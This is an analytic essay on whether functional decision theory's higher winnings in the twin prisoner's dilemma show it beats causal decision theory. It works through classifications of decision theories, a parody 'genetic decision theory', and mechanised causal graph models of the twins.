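In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a follower of FDT has the same two options as a follower of CDT and wants money for the same person. But a follower of CDT thinks of herself as one prisoner whose twin will choose as she does, while a follower of FDT thinks of herself as an algorithm that both prisoners run. If this means they face different decision problems, then comparing the $1,000,000 that the follower of FDT wins with the $1,000 that the follower of CDT wins wouldn't show which theory gives better advice.

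### The incomparability argument

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the three theories problem by problem, and Levinstein and Soares claim in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that followers of FDT "outperform" the others when accurate predictors are around. Some critics think this method is mistaken from the start.

1. Every decision problem contains at least one agent, so what the problem is depends partly on what an agent is.
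2. CDT and EDT, as philosophers usually apply them, treat an agent as one physical thing. FDT treats an agent as an algorithm that several physical things can run.
3. So CDT and FDT address different problems, even when their defenders tell the same story about prisoners or boxes.
4. Winnings can show that one decision rule is better than another only if both rules address the same problem.
5. So FDT's winnings don't show that it is a better decision rule than CDT.

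These critics want philosophers to decide on independent grounds what an agent is, apply every theory to agents of that kind, and only then compare the theories' advice. They allow that agents may turn out to be algorithms, and they aren't defending CDT.

They offer an analogy with ethics. Suppose two people believe that we should produce as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, but only one of them believes that lobsters are conscious. They will behave differently in a kitchen, but we learn nothing about ethics from this because they hold the same ethical theory.

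The analogy supports a weaker conclusion than the critics draw. If lobsters are conscious, the person who boils them is making a mistake, even if it isn't a mistake about ethics. Similarly, a prisoner deciding what to do needs both a correct decision rule and a correct view of what she is. If CDT and FDT differ only in their view of the agent, one of them may still lead her to choose badly. The critics' point is that we can't tell which from her winnings.

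### Three choices and eight theories

The argument relies on a classification of decision theories that Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a conversation with people from the funder Open Philanthropy. He classifies theories by whether they are causal or evidential, whether they update on the agent's observations, and whether they treat the agent as a physical object or an algorithm. These three binary choices give eight possible theories.

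| | Agent as a physical object | Agent as an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, updates on observations | CDT | Timeless decision theory |
| Causal, updateless | Updateless CDT | FDT |
| Evidential, updates on observations | EDT | Algorithmic EDT |
| Evidential, updateless | Updateless EDT | Updateless decision theory, as Wei Dai intended it |

On this grid, FDT is updateless CDT for agents who are algorithms. Garrabrant thinks most decision theorists have never seriously considered the idea "I am an algorithm", and he reads Yudkowsky and Soares's paper mainly as an attempt to argue for it.

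The theories don't fit neatly into the grid. Rob Bensinger, who published the conversation, says that Yudkowsky and Soares meant FDT to be neutral between causal and evidential reasoning, and used a causal version because they thought it would be easier to explain. Demski thinks the choice between physical objects and algorithms combines two ideas. An agent can think of herself as controlling every copy of her, or as controlling a policy that covers everything she might observe. An agent could accept the first idea and still be confused by the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the forecast concerns what she would do if she saw a full box.

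In the twin prisoner's dilemma, neither prisoner learns anything relevant before choosing, so a theory recommends the same choice whether or not it updates. CDT and its updateless version treat agents as physical objects, and both recommend defecting. Timeless decision theory and FDT treat agents as algorithms, and both recommend cooperating. All four theories are causal, so the critics conclude that the view of the agent fully explains why CDT and FDT disagree in this problem.

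They make a similar point about the smoking lesion, where FDT recommends smoking and plain EDT doesn't. Suppose a follower of EDT thinks of herself as an algorithm and considers what she would learn if it returned "smoke". The statistics linking smoking to the lesion come from people who mostly smoke for other reasons. Someone who smokes because a decision theory recommends it isn't typical of that group, so her smoking needn't be a sign of the lesion. On this reasoning, algorithmic EDT also recommends smoking, and FDT's $1,000 advantage disappears once both theories apply to the same kind of agent.

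### Genetic decision theory

The critics also invent a theory, genetic decision theory (GDT), to show that good results can come from a bad view of the agent. In GDT, an agent is her genes, so people with identical genes are one agent. When she chooses, she considers what would happen if the genetic part of her character were different. A follower of GDT who plays the prisoner's dilemma against her identical twin therefore assumes that both will cooperate or both will defect. She prefers the $1,000,000 from mutual cooperation to the $1,000 from mutual defection, so she cooperates.

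Two sisters who follow GDT get $1,000,000 each, and two sisters who follow CDT get $1,000 each. Nobody would take GDT's better result as a reason to believe that an agent is her genes. The critics say that GDT recommends cooperating only because it counts the two sisters as one agent, and that counting them this way also replaces the original problem with another one. They think that the comparison between FDT and CDT has the same two faults.

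The obvious reply is that identical twins sometimes choose differently. If a follower of GDT cooperates and her twin sister defects, she gets nothing, although defecting would have paid her $1,000. An exact copy of a program can't defect while the original cooperates if both get the same inputs and both computers work.

This reply is clearer if the sisters can follow different theories. Suppose each knows which theory the other follows, and they run the same decision function only if both follow FDT. These are one sister's winnings.

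| Theory her sister follows | If she follows GDT | If she follows CDT | If she follows FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| GDT | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| FDT | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

A twin gets $1,000 less by following GDT than by following CDT, whatever theory her sister follows. GDT does better only if we compare two sisters who both follow GDT with two who both follow CDT. Shared genes don't explain this advantage, since two strangers who wrongly believed they were identical twins would also get $1,000,000 each by following GDT.

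FDT does better than GDT in this game. Followers of FDT defect against anyone who doesn't share their decision function, so they never do worse than followers of CDT, and they do much better when they meet each other. GDT is a poor parody of FDT in one respect, because a follower of FDT checks whether the other player decides as she does. A defender of CDT can still say that a sister who follows FDT gives a better opportunity to other followers of FDT than to anyone else.

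### Checking a view of the agent against the facts

The critics agree that GDT has a bad view of the agent, and say this supports their argument. Its followers lose money when they wrongly predict that their sisters will choose as they do. We can discover that mistake by watching how identical twins behave, without comparing anyone's winnings. The critics therefore accept that facts can count against a view of the agent, but deny that we can use such facts to decide which decision rule is better.

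That seems right about GDT, but the same test can't decide whether an agent should think of herself as a body or as an algorithm. A follower of CDT who thinks of herself as one body can still be certain that she will choose as her exact copy does. This counts against the suggestion that the algorithmic view is more accurate because it implies that the two choices will match. She can also accept that Newcomb's predictor has a perfect copy of her in its mind. She two-boxes because she thinks that her act has no influence on the copy, not because she has overlooked it. As long as both views predict the same choices, evidence about how copies behave can't support one view over the other.

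We would need a reason unrelated to how much money anyone wins to prefer treating an agent as an algorithm or as a particular body. Agency might be a high-level phenomenon, in which case describing an agent as a particular body could include details that don't matter to what she is. But treating her as an algorithm requires her to reason about outputs that her algorithm can't return, and someone might prefer to treat agents as bodies for that reason alone.

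### Whether intuitions about cases are evidence

We might still compare views of the agent indirectly, by comparing decision theories. Levinstein and Soares look for problems that they believe should be "uncontroversially fatal" to both CDT and EDT. If cooperating with an exact copy is obviously right, and treating copies as one agent explains why, then we have some reason to treat them that way.

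The critics ask what the view of the agent is supposed to explain. If it only has to produce good results, the genetic view also produces them when both sisters follow GDT. If it has to capture the idea that an agent determines what her exact copies do, we can ask directly which views imply this, without calculating anyone's winnings.

But people can't always tell whether an intuition is about agents or about decision rules. Someone may feel sure that exact copies should cooperate without knowing why. The critics accept that, until she works out the reason, her intuition may be some evidence about what agents are. But they doubt that intuitions are often so hard to analyse, and they add that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend cooperation because it gets the prisoners more money, not because it is good in itself.

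The intuition that an agent should cooperate with an exact copy is weak evidence for a new conception of the agent, because EDT also recommends cooperating, whatever an agent is. We would learn more from a case in which two players run different algorithms but their choices are closely correlated. Suppose the other prisoner's algorithm is unlike the agent's, but the two have made the same choice in 99% of similar games, and the agent can't explain the match in a way that makes her own choice uninformative about the other's. If cooperating still seems right, the shared algorithm can't be what made it seem right in the original case. At least one supporter of the incomparability argument still favors cooperating here, and thinks that this intuition about imperfect copies supports evidential reasoning.

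In XOR blackmail, by contrast, paying the blackmailer is strong evidence that the house has no termites, but many people think the agent should refuse. Someone who thinks the prisoner should cooperate with her twin but the blackmailed agent should refuse to pay can't explain both judgments by saying that correlation always matters or that it never does. She might look for a view of the agent, or of what depends on an agent's choice, that treats the twin prisoner differently from the termites. Intuitions can help here because they are about what each agent should do and don't require adding up winnings.

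### The situation and the agent's representation of it

The incomparability argument depends on what "the same problem" means. It might mean the same situation, which includes the rooms, the computers, the program they run and the rules for paying out money. Or it might mean the same representation, which is the agent's own account of her options and what depends on them. Two prisoners can represent the same situation differently.

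Voting is an everyday example. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asks how he could estimate how many extra votes his favourite candidate gets if he votes, beyond the standard answer of one. A voter who thinks of herself as one body counts only her own ballot, while a voter who thinks of herself as an algorithm might also count the ballots of people who decide in a sufficiently similar way. But the election is the same either way, and an official can count the ballots without knowing how she thinks of herself.

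Demski answers that Beckstead should ask how strongly other people's decisions correlate with his own. He adds that if a voter's decision depends on such unusual reasoning, very few people decide as she does, so she should mostly act as though she had one vote. His answer could change how much she values voting without changing which ballots had been cast.

CDT and FDT can therefore represent a problem differently while their followers face the same situation. The argument's third premise is plausible if "problem" means a representation, but winnings are part of the situation. We can check how much money a prisoner receives without deciding whether she is a body or an algorithm. The critics need a reason beyond the different representations to think that the payments measure different things and so can't be compared.

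A new conception of the agent might change the decision problem by changing whose winnings count. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says that Yudkowsky and Soares judge patterns of behaviour by how good they are for the agent. If the agent is an algorithm, perhaps we should add up the winnings of everyone who runs it. But FDT's formula counts only one prisoner's money, and counting both prisoners' money wouldn't change which choice looks better.

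A better objection to comparing the winnings is that the two players face different opponents, just as Fiona and Carl usually find different contents in the boxes in Newcomb's problem. If we replace a follower of CDT with a follower of FDT, we also have to replace her twin. But this objection doesn't depend on what an agent is, since people who agreed about that could still disagree about whether the comparison is fair.

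Sjölander formalizes the distinction between situations and representations by adding a variable to his model for each person's subjective picture of the world, which he keeps separate from the facts that determine her utility. He also wants a common measure that applies to every theory "regardless of their internal reasoning processes". His measure isn't neutral between causal and evidential standards, but it shows that we can score people's results without adopting their view of themselves.

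Even this framework has to count agents. Sjölander defines an agent by one set of values for all the factors his model leaves unexplained, such as a person's unusual tastes or family history. In practice, this gives one agent for each member of the population. Someone who thinks two copies are one agent might object to counting them separately, but could still check that each copy received the money.

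A description of a situation also has to allow for different kinds of agent. Suppose the predictor in the transparent Newcomb problem fills the second box if and only if it forecasts that the agent will one-box. An agent who one-boxes if and only if she sees that the second box is empty will make every forecast wrong. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, she sees a full box and takes both, and if it forecasts two-boxing, she sees an empty box and takes only that one. The predictor is accurate by stipulation, so the problem can't include such an agent.

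Meacham avoids this by excluding such policies. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* instead has the predictor forecast what the agent would do if she saw a full box. The forecast then depends on her policy, not on an act that depends on the forecast. An agent with any policy can face this version, so followers of different theories can at least start from the same description of the problem.

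### Drawing the twins on a common graph

The same paper, by Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli, describes CDT, EDT and FDT with a single kind of diagram, the mechanised causal graph. This graph adds a second variable, called a mechanism, for each variable in an ordinary causal graph. The mechanism determines how the ordinary variable responds to its influences. The mechanism for an agent's choice is her policy, and the mechanism for a forecast is the predictor's way of making forecasts.

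In MacDermott and colleagues' version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent can see that her opponent has the same source code. She knows the code will compile into the same policy for both of them, but she can find out what that policy does only by deciding. The graph has a policy and a choice for each twin, with an arrow from each policy to that twin's choice and arrows from both choices to the agent's winnings.

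There are two ways to connect the policies, depending on what it means to change one of them:

- **The physical graph.** Changing the agent's policy means changing what the code compiles into on her machine. The source code has arrows to both policies, but neither policy has an arrow to the other, so her twin's policy stays the same.
- **The logical graph.** Changing her policy means changing how the code compiles wherever anyone runs it. Her policy has an arrow to her twin's, so her twin's policy changes too.

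Each theory then corresponds to an operation on a graph. E is the agent's expected winnings, and d is the option she is considering. As before, "do" means setting a variable.

EDT: E(winnings | choice = d)

CDT: E(winnings | do(choice = d))

FDT: E(winnings | do(policy = d))

EDT requires the agent to condition on her choice, which means treating it as something she has learned. Her choice is evidence about her policy, which is evidence about the source code and therefore about her twin. CDT requires her to remove the arrow from her policy to her choice before setting the choice, so her choice is no longer evidence about her twin. FDT requires her to set her policy in the logical graph, and her twin's policy changes with it.

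MacDermott and colleagues' full classification has six theories. The table gives the values for perfect copies with Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, where q is the agent's credence that her twin cooperates.

| Theory | What the agent does | Graph | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on her choice | Either | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on her policy | Either | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
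| CDT | Sets her choice | Physical | $1,000,000 × q | $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 |
| Updateless CDT | Sets her policy | Physical | $1,000,000 × q | $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 |
| FDT that updates | Sets her choice | Logical, with an arrow from her choice to her policy | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| FDT | Sets her policy | Logical | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The table shows that updatelessness makes no difference to the advice here. It also shows that, even when the agent chooses a policy, a causal theory recommends cooperating only if she thinks that changing her policy would change her twin's.

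We can use the logical graph for both CDT and FDT. Under CDT, the agent sets only her choice, so her policy and her twin's policy stay the same, and defecting is $1,000 better. Under FDT, she sets her policy, which changes both choices, so cooperating is $999,000 better. Both theories can use the same description of the rooms and payments, and the graph shows that they disagree about whether the agent sets her choice or her policy.

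But a defender of CDT can understand the logical graph without accepting that its arrow between the policies represents anything the agent can influence. MacDermott and colleagues present the physical graph as the causal theorist's perspective and the logical graph as the functional theorist's. They have given the two sides a common language, but haven't shown that both must accept the same model.

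The logical graph also depends on which prisoner draws it. Each would draw an arrow from her own policy to her twin's, but a description of the situation shouldn't depend on who gives it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the policies could be drawn as influencing each other, but they choose to model the problem from one agent's point of view. Yudkowsky and Soares's graph avoids the asymmetry by including the output of the shared function, with arrows to both choices, but a defender of CDT will again deny that the agent can set that output when she chooses.

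Experiments don't settle which graph the agent should use. An engineer could change the compiled code on one machine, or change the source code before copying it onto both. Defenders of CDT and FDT would agree about what happens in each case but still disagree about which change the prisoner should imagine when she decides.

### A view of the agent or a view of dependence

MacDermott and colleagues have six theories instead of Garrabrant's eight because they don't treat the agent's nature as a separate choice. They think the agent's nature makes no difference to an evidential theory, because an agent who learns what she will do here and now also learns something about what similar agents do in similar situations, and vice versa. For causal theories, they describe the choice between treating the agent as a body and treating her as an algorithm as a choice between physical and logical causation.

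This suggests a different answer to the incomparability argument. We can say that both theories are about the same prisoner, who wants the same money, but differ on what depends on her choice, which decision theorists have always disagreed about. EDT and CDT also represent Newcomb's problem differently, since they differ on which states a choice leaves unchanged, yet the critics treat them as rival answers to one problem. The critics need to explain why a disagreement about logical dependence changes the problem when a disagreement about causal dependence doesn't.

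The proposal to read FDT as a theory of commitment makes the same distinction. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) quotes the complaint that FDT "is not playing the same game as CDT or EDT", but it treats the question of how similar agents' choices are related as part of decision theory. On that classification, a dispute about whether one twin's choice depends on the other's is still a dispute between decision theories.

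The critics can reply with the smoking lesion, where they argued that an evidential theory gives different advice if the agent thinks of herself as an algorithm. That would mean her nature matters even without causal reasoning. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that Dai's updateless decision theory, which he intended to be evidential, seems to disagree with updateless EDT about the lesion, but they prefer to interpret his theory as using logical causation. Neither Dai's theory nor FDT has a complete formal definition, so it is hard to tell whether this interpretation is right or just simplifies the classification.

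Whichever classification we use, the incomparability argument applies less well to Newcomb's problem than to the twin prisoner's dilemma. MacDermott and colleagues draw Newcomb's problem with an arrow from the agent's policy to the predictor's way of making forecasts, and count this as ordinary physical influence. An agent who sets her policy therefore changes the forecast. Updateless CDT then recommends one-boxing, as FDT does, but doesn't require her to think of herself as an algorithm.

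This works only if she had the policy before the predictor examined her. If she did, we can use the critics' own grid to compare CDT with updateless CDT, since both treat the agent as a physical object. One-boxers' extra winnings then raise the question of whether to judge acts or policies, which the critics agree belongs to decision theory.
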